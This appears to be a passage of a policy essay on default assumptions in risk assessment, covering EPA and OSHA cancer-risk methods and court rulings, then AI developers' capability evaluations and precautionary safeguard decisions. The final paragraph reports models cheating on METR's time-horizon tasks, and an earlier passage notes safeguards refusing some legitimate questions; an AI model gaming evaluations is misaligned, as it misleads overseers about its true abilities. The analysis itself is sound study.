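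A different idea of "expected" may explain the gap. Elsewhere in the article, Belzer says the maximum likelihood method finds the expected value, but it finds the most likely value. As the solvent's tumour counts showed, that value can drop close to zero if the results for a few animals change. In a comparison that Finkel discusses, a single tumour changed the most likely risk by a factor of 174 but the upper limit by only 25%. Any upper limit looks greatly exaggerated when compared with a best estimate that happens to be near zero.

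### Not every assumption is cautious

The table of compounded percentiles assumes that every input is at its 95th percentile. If one of three inputs is at its 95th percentile, another at its median and the third at its 20th, the product is only at the 68th percentile of the risk distribution. Real assessments mix inputs in this way. They may combine high values for how long people stay at home with the unstated assumption that untested chemicals are harmless.

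Even straight-line extrapolation can understate a risk. For vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer in people, a straight line from animals that breathed 2,500 and 6,000 parts per million gave one-ninth the potency of a line from animals that breathed no more than 200. Enzymes in the body convert vinyl chloride into a more harmful substance, but they reach their limit at high concentrations, so adding more gas then causes few extra tumours.

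Exposure models can err in both directions. Models of how smoke spreads assumed flat ground, so hills and buildings could make their estimates too high in one place and too low in another, especially near the chimney. At a copper smelter in Tacoma, the EPA lowered its estimate of arsenic from the main stacks about fourfold, but it also found that it had underestimated leaks from valves and other equipment by about half. The leaks were nearer the ground, where people breathe, so the two corrections roughly offset each other.

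Finkel argued that cautious assumptions could compensate for whatever an assessment leaves out. For example, assessors had often ignored the vapour people breathe while showering, which can expose them to more of a contaminant than drinking the water does. Belzer answered that assessors had since added many of these missing routes of exposure without relaxing their other assumptions, and so had combined the worst case from each into a "mega-worst case". Both points have merit, but cautious assumptions offset omissions only by luck. Assessors can't tell whether a high estimate of water consumption makes up for an ignored chemical without estimating that chemical's risk.

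Multiplying high percentiles exaggerates risk less when errors in the inputs tend to run in the same direction, because they cancel less often and extreme outcomes become more likely. For example, an assessor who overlooks a route of exposure may underestimate both the concentration that people encounter and the number of people exposed. With *g* at 3 and a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of three inputs, the product of their 95th percentiles falls at the 98th percentile instead of the 99.8th, and is six times the mean instead of 37 times. With perfect correlation, the product stays at the 95th percentile. Multiplying exaggerates risk more when inputs offset each other. Heavier people tend to drink more water, so a calculation that combines a large intake with a small body describes almost nobody.

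### Checking the estimates

Compounding is easiest to demonstrate when an agency has set its own target for caution. For Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, the EPA had decided that no more than 5% to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above its goal. In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993), Burmaster and Harris argued that the EPA's instructions to assessors combined so many cautious values that cleanups would be far more protective than the agency intended. Their criticism is harder to dismiss than a general complaint that the EPA is too cautious, because they accept the level of caution it chose and object only that its method overshoots that level.

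Analysts can test a particular estimate with a **Monte Carlo** simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible risks. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, studied two measures for comparing an ordinary estimate with such a distribution: the percentile at which the estimate falls, and the ratio of the estimate to the value at the percentile the assessor was aiming for.

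Two case studies in the National Research Council's 1994 report had opposite results. For a coal-fired power plant, a simulation covering exposure and potency put the EPA's estimate at the 83rd percentile. The 95th percentile was 2.5 times higher, and there was about a 1% chance that the estimate was too low by more than a factor of ten. For butadiene, an industrial chemical, the EPA put the risk to the most exposed person at about 0.1, while the study's "reasonable worst-case" figure was 0.0015, nearly 70 times lower.

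The butadiene comparison is less informative than it looks because the study mixed incompatible models of the chemical's potency. Both studies also combined uncertainty about the true values with real differences between people, so an estimate at the 83rd percentile could be too low for a highly exposed resident and too high for a typical one.

Risk estimates can also be checked against data on people. Allen and colleagues (1988) compared potencies estimated from animals with those estimated from human studies. Even a study that finds no excess of cancer can set an upper limit on potency, and Goodman and Wilson (1991) used such limits. In the National Academies appendix, Finkel cited both papers among the limited evidence that existing estimates were not markedly too high.

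Suppose that 1,000 people work with the solvent, that 50 of them would normally die of cancer, and that 50 do. Because of chance variation, the solvent could still have caused up to about 13 of those deaths, a risk of 1.3%. If the risk predicted from animal tests was 10% for these workers, the prediction was far too high. If it was 1%, the study can't show that the prediction was too high, even if the true risk is zero. Such a check can therefore reveal a large exaggeration but not a modest one.

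The choice of people and chemicals to study can bias the comparison between human and animal estimates in either direction. Workers are often healthier than other people, so human studies may understate potency and make the animal estimates look inflated. But positive human data exist mainly for chemicals potent enough in people to cause a visible excess of disease, and animal estimates for those chemicals are less likely to be too high.

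These comparisons test potency estimates, but the critics' best examples concern exposure. Even if potency estimates are reasonable on average, assuming that someone drinks two litres of water a day for seventy years could still exaggerate the risk to a typical resident.

### Choosing the level of caution once

Belzer and Finkel disagreed about how much the EPA exaggerated risk, but they supported a similar remedy. Assessors would describe each input by a distribution, combine the distributions, and let an official choose a level of caution for the final risk. With three inputs, a *g* of 3 and a median risk of one in a million, an official who wants the 95th percentile would use 23 in a million. Multiplying the three inputs' 95th percentiles would give 226 in a million.

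William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA, had asked in 1984 for distributions instead of "magic numbers". But in its 1991 guidance for Superfund sites, the agency called quantitative uncertainty analysis usually impractical or unnecessary, and warned that it could give "a false sense of certainty". The 1994 committee replied that ignoring uncertainty creates more false certainty than estimating it badly. The EPA later set conditions for Monte Carlo analysis, requiring analysts to account for moderate or strong correlations between inputs and show where any ordinary estimates fall on the resulting distributions.

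Nuclear engineers have run into the same problem. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* calls excessive caution "relatively common" in the documents that justify a plant's safety. One symptom is that a plant appears to have many shortcomings while a similar or more hazardous plant elsewhere has few. In *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, El-Shanawany notes that the cautious assumptions in the calculations behind a plant's risk model are often hidden, and suggests replacing them with probability distributions.

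Using distributions doesn't always lower an estimate. Portier and Kaplan reached their higher limit for methylene chloride by giving each of the model's 46 biological quantities a plausible range, running the model 1,000 times with random values, and taking the 50th-highest potency as the upper limit.

An official also has to choose which summary of the distribution to use, because the 95th percentile can be below the mean. The 1994 committee suggested the average of the highest 5% of values, which is always above both. In the three-input example, this average is about 74 in a million, still only a third of the compounded figure. But it depends even more on the extreme tail than the mean does.

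Better data can then lower the estimate without anyone becoming less cautious. The committee suggested that emissions estimates calculated from standard emission factors might be uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction, and estimates based on tests at the plant by a factor of about ten. If those ranges cover roughly 95% of the possibilities, testing lowers the 95th percentile from 44 times the median to about seven times.

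None of this determines whether the solvent has a threshold. The figure of 23 in a million depends on the straight line being right, and if there is a threshold, the residents' risk may be zero. An analyst could combine both models in one simulation by assigning odds to them. At even odds, the 95th percentile of the blended distribution would be about 11 in a million. At nine to one in favour of a threshold, it would be one in a million, and if the probability of a threshold were above 95%, it would be zero.

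The odds given to each model affect that simulation's result more than any measurement does, yet they come from expert judgement. The committee accepted blending models this way for ranking risks. For example, if one chemical has even a 20% chance of having a threshold, a factory should not get full credit for reducing it while emitting more of another that almost certainly has none. But for setting standards, the committee wanted a separate distribution for each model, with the default model's distribution as the main input. The official can then choose a percentile for the measured quantities, but she still needs a rule for when to depart from the default, because that determines which distribution she uses.

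## What have courts required of default assumptions?

In the early 1970s, EPA lawyers asked a hearing officer in a pesticide case to accept their general principles about cancer as established facts, so that the agency would not have to prove them again. The hearing officer refused, as Barnard, McClellan and Morgan (2001) recount in *The Time Has Come for Reconsidering the Role of Generic Default Assumptions*. Since then, courts have reviewed defaults only indirectly. A company cannot sue over a risk estimate in the EPA's IRIS database until the agency uses the estimate in a regulation. Judges then ask whether the regulation satisfies the statute.

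Courts have generally let agencies use cautious assumptions where evidence is lacking. But they have struck down regulations when an agency used an assumption in place of a finding the law required, or kept an assumption after accepting the evidence against it.

### Acting before proof

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979. The Clean Air Act allowed it to regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". People also take in lead from food and water, so nobody could show exactly how much harm the lead from cars had done.

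A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears most challenges to EPA rules, overturned the order in January 1975. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel wanted the EPA to establish first that car emissions added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population.

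In 1976, the full D.C. Circuit reversed that decision by a close vote in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The majority held that the EPA could assess the risk of harm and, if the risk was significant, act before the harm occurred. It noted that agencies sometimes have to decide with "little or no evidence at all". It also deferred to the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger".

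The panel's test would have made most defaults useless in court, since agencies need them when they lack proof. But the majority's ruling did not establish that an agency could simply presume a significant risk. The majority relied on a law written to prevent future harm, and the EPA had studied the evidence on lead before concluding that the risk was significant.

### Benzene and significant risk

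OSHA, the workplace safety agency, came close to doing that in 1978, when it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations. OSHA assumed that no level of any carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set each limit at the lowest level that industry could feasibly meet.

OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 ppm. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, and those three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. But Dow's researchers did not consider this proof, because the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and no leukaemia deaths had turned up among workers exposed to much more benzene. OSHA said it could not draw a dose-response curve. An industry witness drew one and estimated that current exposures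 would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, but OSHA rejected the estimate.

The law defined a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. For toxic substances, it required OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible and on the "best available evidence", that no employee would suffer material harm to health. The government argued that this second provision called for the lowest feasible limit. OSHA estimated that the new limit would cost $266 million for equipment, plus around $200 million in the first year and $34 million a year after that, and would reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

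In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people would call driving a car unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that benzene posed a significant risk at 10 ppm, and that a lower limit would reduce it, before considering what was feasible. Stevens also pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own theory. It had excused employers from monitoring and medical tests below 0.5 ppm because the benefits were too small, even though it assumed that some risk remained at those levels.

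Stevens put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. He added that this requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapour significant. OSHA could decide where to draw the line between those two levels of risk. It could also interpret its data using conservative assumptions, as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them.

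According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary, only two other justices joined the part of Stevens's opinion that discusses the burden of proof and allows conservative assumptions. Justice Powell, who provided the fifth vote, joined most of the rest but not that part. The allowance is still a fairly safe guide, because the four dissenters would have upheld the whole standard. Powell suggested that OSHA might base some of its findings on general policies that it had properly adopted, but it had not yet formally adopted its cancer policy when it issued the benzene limit.

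The ruling let OSHA use defaults to estimate the size of a risk, but required it to make an estimate. The figure OSHA rejected might have helped its case. Two deaths every six years would amount to 15 over a 45-year working life, or one for every 2,000 of the 30,000 workers, which is not far from Stevens's example of a significant risk. OSHA could also have used safety factors. It noted that benzene caused blood disorders at 25 to 40 ppm, and that agencies customarily divided such a level by 10 to 100. That would give a limit between 0.25 and 4 ppm, but OSHA did not base its 1 ppm limit on this reasoning.

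The dissenters in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* thought the plurality had invented the requirement, and Justice Marshall accused it of ignoring the plain meaning of the law. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) likewise found no basis in the statute for requiring numbers, and warned that similar rulings on climate would leave agencies to choose between inaction and claiming more certainty than they had. Although Stevens wrote that OSHA had no duty to calculate an exact probability, an agency that offers no estimate will struggle to show that a risk is significant. The ruling therefore gives the agency a strong reason to calculate one, and at low doses it needs a default to do so.

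In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm benzene limit again, now estimating that 45 years of exposure to 10 ppm would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The requirement to find a significant risk did not prevent the limit, but workers waited nine years for it. The same requirement can also justify leaving a limit unchanged. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, OSHA declined in 1985 to lower exposure limits for dust in the cottonseed industry because it found too little evidence that workers faced a significant risk that lower limits would substantially reduce. Medical experts still recommended monitoring workers' health, partly to gather the missing evidence. Stevens had suggested similar monitoring for benzene, so that OSHA could check its assumptions and lower the limit if they proved wrong.

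### One rat study

A court had already struck down the Consumer Product Safety Commission's 1978 cancer guidelines when the commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools in April 1982. The commission used a computer model and a study of rats that breathed formaldehyde to estimate that people living with the foam faced a cancer risk as high as 51 in a million. The law required it to support a ban with substantial evidence.

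The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had also ruled against OSHA on benzene, overturned the ban a year later in *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). The judges considered it bad science to estimate a risk precisely from a single experiment. Of 240 rats given the highest dose, 103 developed nasal cancer, and the judges thought that 20 more or fewer cases would have changed the estimate drastically. They also objected that many of the Commission's measurements came from homes whose residents had complained, and those homes might not be typical.

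The second objection is stronger than the first. If the estimate is based on a straight line drawn from the highest dose, 20 fewer tumours would lower it by only about a fifth. The study was also far larger than the usual test, which has 50 animals at each dose. If a single experiment of that size cannot support an estimate, few animal studies can. A better criticism would have been of the extrapolation, because the results at lower doses did not fit a straight line.

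The Commission asked the court to reconsider, claiming that the ruling contained factual and legal errors. The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court, and the ban ended. The Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government appeals, said in a letter quoted in CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* that his decision did not reflect disagreement with the merits of the ban.

### What "safe" means when every dose carries some risk

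The Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that provided "an ample margin of safety". The EPA assumed that vinyl chloride had no harmless dose, so any limit above zero would leave some risk. It based the limit on what pollution controls could achieve at a reasonable cost. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that if the EPA could not find a harmless dose, it had to prohibit all emissions.

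In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987), the full D.C. Circuit rejected both positions. Like Stevens, the judges held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". The EPA first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, considering only health. It could then consider cost and feasibility in setting a stricter limit as a margin of safety. Under the linear default, a risk-free standard would have required a ban on every carcinogen in the air. After the ruling, the EPA could still use the default to estimate risk, but officials had to decide openly how much risk was too much. The EPA set the usual upper limit at a lifetime risk of about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person.

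Drinking water falls under a different law, which requires the EPA to set an unenforceable goal at a level with no known or expected harm to health, plus a margin of safety, and then an enforceable limit as close to the goal as feasible. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Mikva, upheld goals of zero for five organic compounds that the EPA considered known or probable carcinogens. The same no-threshold assumption could lead to a goal of zero in water but not to a ban on emissions into the air, because the two laws set different requirements.

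### Hundreds of limits in one rule

OSHA had found that setting limits one substance at a time was very slow, so in 1989 it issued limits for 428 substances in a single rule. Many of the limits were based on safety factors. Unions thought some limits were too weak, while companies thought others were too strict, and both sides sued.

In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit allowed OSHA to combine many substances in one rule but held that it had to justify each limit separately. OSHA had to show that a substance posed a significant risk at current exposures and that the new limit would reduce that risk. It also had to explain the safety factor it chose for each substance. The judges took the benzene ruling to mean that OSHA could use assumptions only if they had "some basis in reputable scientific evidence".

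The judges struck down all the limits, so OSHA returned to the older ones, many of which it had taken from industry and professional bodies in 1971. OSHA had never had to show that those older limits addressed a significant risk. The ruling protected companies from poorly explained limits, but it left workers with limits based on even older judgements. It also meant that a general method would save much less time, because an agency that declares a safety factor of ten in advance still has to explain why that factor suits each substance.

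### Chloroform

Chlorine kills microbes in drinking water, but it also produces chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents. In 1994 the EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform because it had no data suggesting a harmless dose. Two years later, Congress required the agency to base such decisions on "the best available, peer-reviewed science" and to finish its rule on disinfectants by November 1998.

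By then, a panel of experts convened by the International Life Sciences Institute under the EPA's auspices had studied how chloroform causes tumours. It concluded that chloroform was a likely human carcinogen above a certain range of doses but unlikely to cause cancer below it. Chloroform apparently causes tumours through cell injury and regrowth, not by acting on DNA, so a dose too small to injure cells should cause none.

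In March 1998 the EPA accepted this conclusion, although it acknowledged that scientists had not established the precise mechanism. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion (ppb) based on cancer risk, one-thousandth of the safe dose implied by the animal studies. But chloroform can also damage the liver at lower doses, so the agency proposed 300 ppb.

The EPA based the lower figure on a reference dose of 0.01 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. A 70 kg adult who drinks two litres of water a day would reach this dose at 0.01 × 70 / 2 = 0.35 mg per litre, or 350 ppb. The agency assumed that 80% of a person's chloroform comes from drinking water, which gives 280 ppb, or about 300. If only 20% comes from drinking water, the goal falls to 70 ppb.

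In December 1998 the EPA issued its final rule with a goal of zero. It still said the science supporting a threshold was "well founded", but it wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before abandoning a long-standing policy. It could not do that before the deadline, and chlorine manufacturers sued over the rule.

The EPA argued that the goal made no practical difference, since it did not change the enforceable limit. In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A.*, Judge Williams (2000) disagreed, because the EPA also used such goals when cleaning up contaminated sites. At one site in California it had set a target of 6 ppb for chloroform, the concentration at which the straight-line default gave a risk of one in a million. The proposed goal of 300 ppb was 50 times higher.

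On the day the judges heard the case, the Science Advisory Board released a draft report that also supported a threshold. The EPA soon stopped defending the zero goal and asked the court to cancel it without issuing an opinion. The court issued one anyway, partly because the agency had not promised to set a goal above zero.

Williams rejected each of the EPA's reasons for returning to zero. The agency could consult its advisers and change its mind later, but it could not disregard the best evidence it already had just because future evidence might contradict it, which is always possible. Calling the goal "interim" made no difference. Uncertainty about how much chloroform comes from water might have justified choosing 70 ppb instead of 300, but not a figure outside that range.

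The EPA also described a goal above zero as a major departure from its policy. Williams replied that the result was new but followed from existing policy. Under the agency's proposed guidelines of 1996, assessors were to drop the linear default when they had enough evidence that a straight line was not "the most reasonable working judgment". The manufacturers won without challenging the default itself, by holding the EPA to its own rule for when to drop it.

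The EPA removed the zero goal in 2000. In 2006 it set a new goal of 70 ppb, assuming that only 20% of exposure comes from drinking water. The agency had replaced the linear default, but the new goal still depended on defaults for drinking habits, body weight and differences between people.

In a later case under the same law, the D.C. Circuit (2003) upheld the EPA's limits for radium, uranium and other radioactive substances in drinking water. The challengers claimed that the agency had failed to use the best available science. The EPA had kept the linear model despite arguments for a threshold. Unlike in the chloroform case, it had not accepted the evidence against its assumption.

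### Ethylene oxide and the end of *Chevron* deference

Manufacturers use ethylene oxide to make antifreeze and plastics, and hospitals use it to sterilise medical equipment. In 2020 the EPA tightened emission limits for certain chemical plants after estimating that the most exposed neighbours faced a cancer risk four times what it generally considered acceptable. The estimate came from a 2016 IRIS assessment that had taken 18 years.

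The EPA had data on about 17,000 workers at sterilising plants, so it did not have to extrapolate from animals. It compared several curves and chose two joined straight lines, the first steeper than the second, so the estimated risk rises fastest at low exposures, the ones that matter to people living near a plant. In 1983 the National Academies committee had thought most specialists would disregard a curve of roughly that shape, but the EPA replied that researchers had since seen similar patterns for many workplace carcinogens. Texas's environmental agency preferred a single, shallower line, which gave a risk about 3,000 times lower.

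Companies argued that the EPA's curve predicted more deaths than had occurred among the workers in the study. The EPA answered that workers tend to be healthier than other people, and that Texas had allowed for a difference of 15% to 16% when the data indicated 22% to 28%. The companies did not address this answer in their briefs.

In *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel upheld the rule. Judge Garcia wrote the opinion. The judges gave the EPA an "extreme degree of deference" on scientific questions within its expertise, and would reject a model only if it bore "no rational relationship" to the data. Garcia accepted that the Texas model might have advantages, but the EPA had considered it and explained why it did not fit the data. The companies had not identified any issue raised during the rulemaking that the agency failed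 to answer.

Six weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had ended another kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. They must now decide for themselves what the law means. *DC Circuit rebuffs bid to block EPA chemical emissions crackdown* (King, 2024) reported that the companies had tried to use this change against the EPA. The change did not help them because they mainly disputed data. *DC Circuit Makes Clear Loper Bright Did Not End Deference to Agency* (Morgan Lewis, 2024) also distinguishes interpreting laws from finding facts.

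Courts should therefore still give considerable deference to an agency's choice between a straight line and a threshold. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a dispute over a proposed railway in Utah, the Supreme Court repeated that judges should be at their most deferential when reviewing an agency's scientific predictions. But judges will now decide for themselves what phrases such as "will endanger" and "best available" require. The 1976 majority partly deferred to the EPA on the meaning of "will endanger", so the agency might find a similar case harder to win today.

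Deference can also protect an agency that changes its mind. On 13 March 2026 the EPA proposed repealing a 2024 rule on emissions from ethylene oxide sterilising plants, as Goldhaber describes in *The Ethylene Oxide Dilemma*. Earthjustice's *Comments on EPA's Proposal to Repeal Public Health Regulations for Ethylene Oxide* argues that the agency misread the law and did not adequately explain why it changed its position on the 2016 estimate. A court would decide the legal question for itself but would probably defer to a well-explained change in the agency's scientific judgment. The 2024 ruling established only that the EPA's estimate was reasonable, so a different estimate could be reasonable too.

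### Where the rulings conflict

| Case | What the law required | What the agency assumed | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in gasoline (1976) | Emissions "will endanger" health | It could act on a significant risk before proof of harm | For the EPA |
| Benzene (1980) | Limits "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe work | No level is safe, so the lowest feasible limit applies | Against OSHA |
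| Foam insulation (1983) | Substantial evidence of an unreasonable risk | One rat study can support a precise estimate | Against the Commission |
| Vinyl chloride (1987) | "An ample margin of safety" | With no harmless dose, cost and technology can set the limit | Against the EPA |
| 428 workplace limits (1992) | A significant risk from each substance | General safety factors are enough | Against OSHA |
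| Chloroform (2000) | "Best available" science | Zero, pending further review | Against the EPA |
| Radioactive substances in water (2003) | "Best available" science | A straight line | For the EPA |
| Ethylene oxide (2024) | Acceptable risk, then a margin of safety | A steeper line at low exposures | For the EPA |

None of these courts prohibited the straight-line default. When an agency lost, the judges usually objected to how it got from that assumption to a regulation. OSHA never showed that the risk from benzene was significant, and the EPA considered the cost of controlling vinyl chloride before deciding what risk was acceptable.

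The foam ruling is the hardest to reconcile with the others. The judges examined the evidence much more closely than the D.C. Circuit did in the ethylene oxide case, and they gave little weight to the 1980 plurality's allowance for conservative assumptions. The legal test explains part of the difference. The Commission needed "substantial evidence", while EPA air rules only have to avoid being "arbitrary" or "capricious". But OSHA also needed substantial evidence, and Stevens thought it could meet that test with cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported.

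The chloroform ruling shows most clearly that, under the drinking-water law, an agency cannot keep a default once it accepts contrary evidence. Williams relied mainly on the words "best available", but he also found the zero goal arbitrary. Courts commonly use "arbitrary" for a decision that contradicts the evidence before the agency, so the EPA might well have lost under another law too.

The case would be harder if an agency considered a threshold likely but a straight line still plausible. Under Finkel's rule, the EPA would keep the straight line. It could defend that as a policy choice under a law that requires an ample margin of safety. Under a law that requires the best available science, a company could argue that the agency must use the model it considers more likely. The chloroform ruling does not settle this, because the EPA had already accepted the threshold in that case. The agency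 also lost partly because it had written down when assessors should drop the default. Its 2005 guidelines omitted the sentence telling assessors to use the more reasonable judgement, so the next company has less basis for a similar challenge.

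## Which default inferences do AI risk assessments already make?

Like the EPA, AI developers have written down some of their defaults, in voluntary safety policies. Outsiders can infer others only from what the companies do or leave untested.

A developer usually begins by naming dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. For each one it sets a **capability threshold**, the level at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards. It then runs **capability evaluations**, tests of what a model can do, which include multiple-choice questions, long tasks with software tools, probing by specialists, and trials in which people attempt a task with or without the model's help. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run tests, as do outside groups such as the non-profit METR, which measures how much work models can do on their own.

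Nobody makes a weapon in these tests, so assessors have to infer the danger from something easier to measure. They also have to assume a baseline for **uplift**, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other resources. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's is those available in 2023. A fixed year ignores the help a person could get from other companies' newer models, so it can overstate what one more release adds. But it also keeps the standard from loosening as all the companies' models improve together.

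### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include stronger protection against theft of the model and programs that block dangerous answers. Anthropic designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not found that Opus 4 could give such help.

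Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This is a default in the EPA's sense because it was declared in advance and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants weaker safeguards.

The most direct evidence came from a trial that Anthropic described in the Opus 4 system card, the safety report published with the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, and every participant's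 plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

That was reasonable, because small groups give imprecise results. Anthropic reported both averages with a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those ranges, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The upper limit of 5 was also of little use in this trial, because the comparison group averaged 25% and even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4.

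Other tests of biological knowledge and skill gave mixed results.

| Test | Level set beforehand | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable, 5 or more significant | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules out ASL-3, above 0.8 indicates it | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
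| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model was |

Anthropic had no formula for combining these results. It weighed them together, much as the EPA has done since 2005, and discounted some. It judged the image questions too easy to be informative because an earlier model had already beaten the experts. It judged the weapons questions unreliable because people had graded them by hand. Both decisions are defensible, but an assessor who can discount tests after seeing the scores has some of the freedom that defaults are meant to remove.

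The tests only partly determined the outcome. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous release to put the stronger safeguards on its next frontier model even if it had not yet established that it needed them. It wanted to have them ready early and start improving them. Anthropic also reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it did not specify what evidence would be enough.

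This default is more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. If Opus 4 was in fact below the threshold, Anthropic used some extra computing and its blocking programs refused some legitimate questions. Anthropic expected both effects to be modest. It has since rewritten the policy, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

### A precaution without a written rule

OpenAI reached a similar result less formally. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, as "High" in biology and chemistry. It said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had activated the safeguards anyway. OpenAI repeated this reasoning almost word for word for a version of GPT-5. In February 2026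 it took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, this time over cyberattacks.

*Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the July decision as a model for other developers. But the main provisions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) did not require that decision. An internal group considers the test results and all other evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the automated tests stay below levels set beforehand, the group may conclude that it has not. Staff must start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, but no rule requires them to classify it as High when the evidence is unclear.

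The precaution was therefore an unwritten default, like the standard for departures that the 1994 committee had to infer from the EPA's past decisions. It has the same weakness, because OpenAI could resolve the next unclear case the other way without breaking its own rules.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the higher "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI based its statement on expert assessments and on preliminary test results from the previous few days.

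OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, it paused only the internal work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. That response fits another provision, which requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. In practice, OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as a separate category, with stronger consequences than High and weaker ones than Critical, although the framework doesn't define such a category. Anthropic's rule would have been simpler to apply, because a company that treats a model as having crossed a threshold must apply all the consequences of crossing it.

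On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical. The company said the same day that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded from further tests that the model met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features.

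If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it could have kept working with Astra under the old controls for another 25 days. The precaution was justified in this case, at least by OpenAI's own later judgement. The biology cases are harder to assess, because OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their safeguards without establishing whether those models needed them.

### Test scores and full ability

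A model can fail a test because it cannot do the task or because the testers did not bring out its full ability. Bringing out that ability, through prompting, tools or further training, is called **elicitation**. OpenAI's framework describes the result of any one attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since users may later find better methods. The company promises to account for this uncertainty but does not say how. An assessor who simply compares the score with the threshold treats the lower bound as the model's true ability, which understates the danger.

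In a 2025 Anthropic test on a set of AI research tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suggested that the prompts, which its staff had mainly tuned for the older model, might explain part of the difference. Both scores were well below 0.6, the level at which the company would have looked more closely, so the prompts probably didn't change the conclusion. But if Opus 4 had scored 0.55, the same problem could have hidden an ability above that threshold.

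Cheating creates the opposite problem. METR estimates a model's **time horizon**, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating in the same set of answers.

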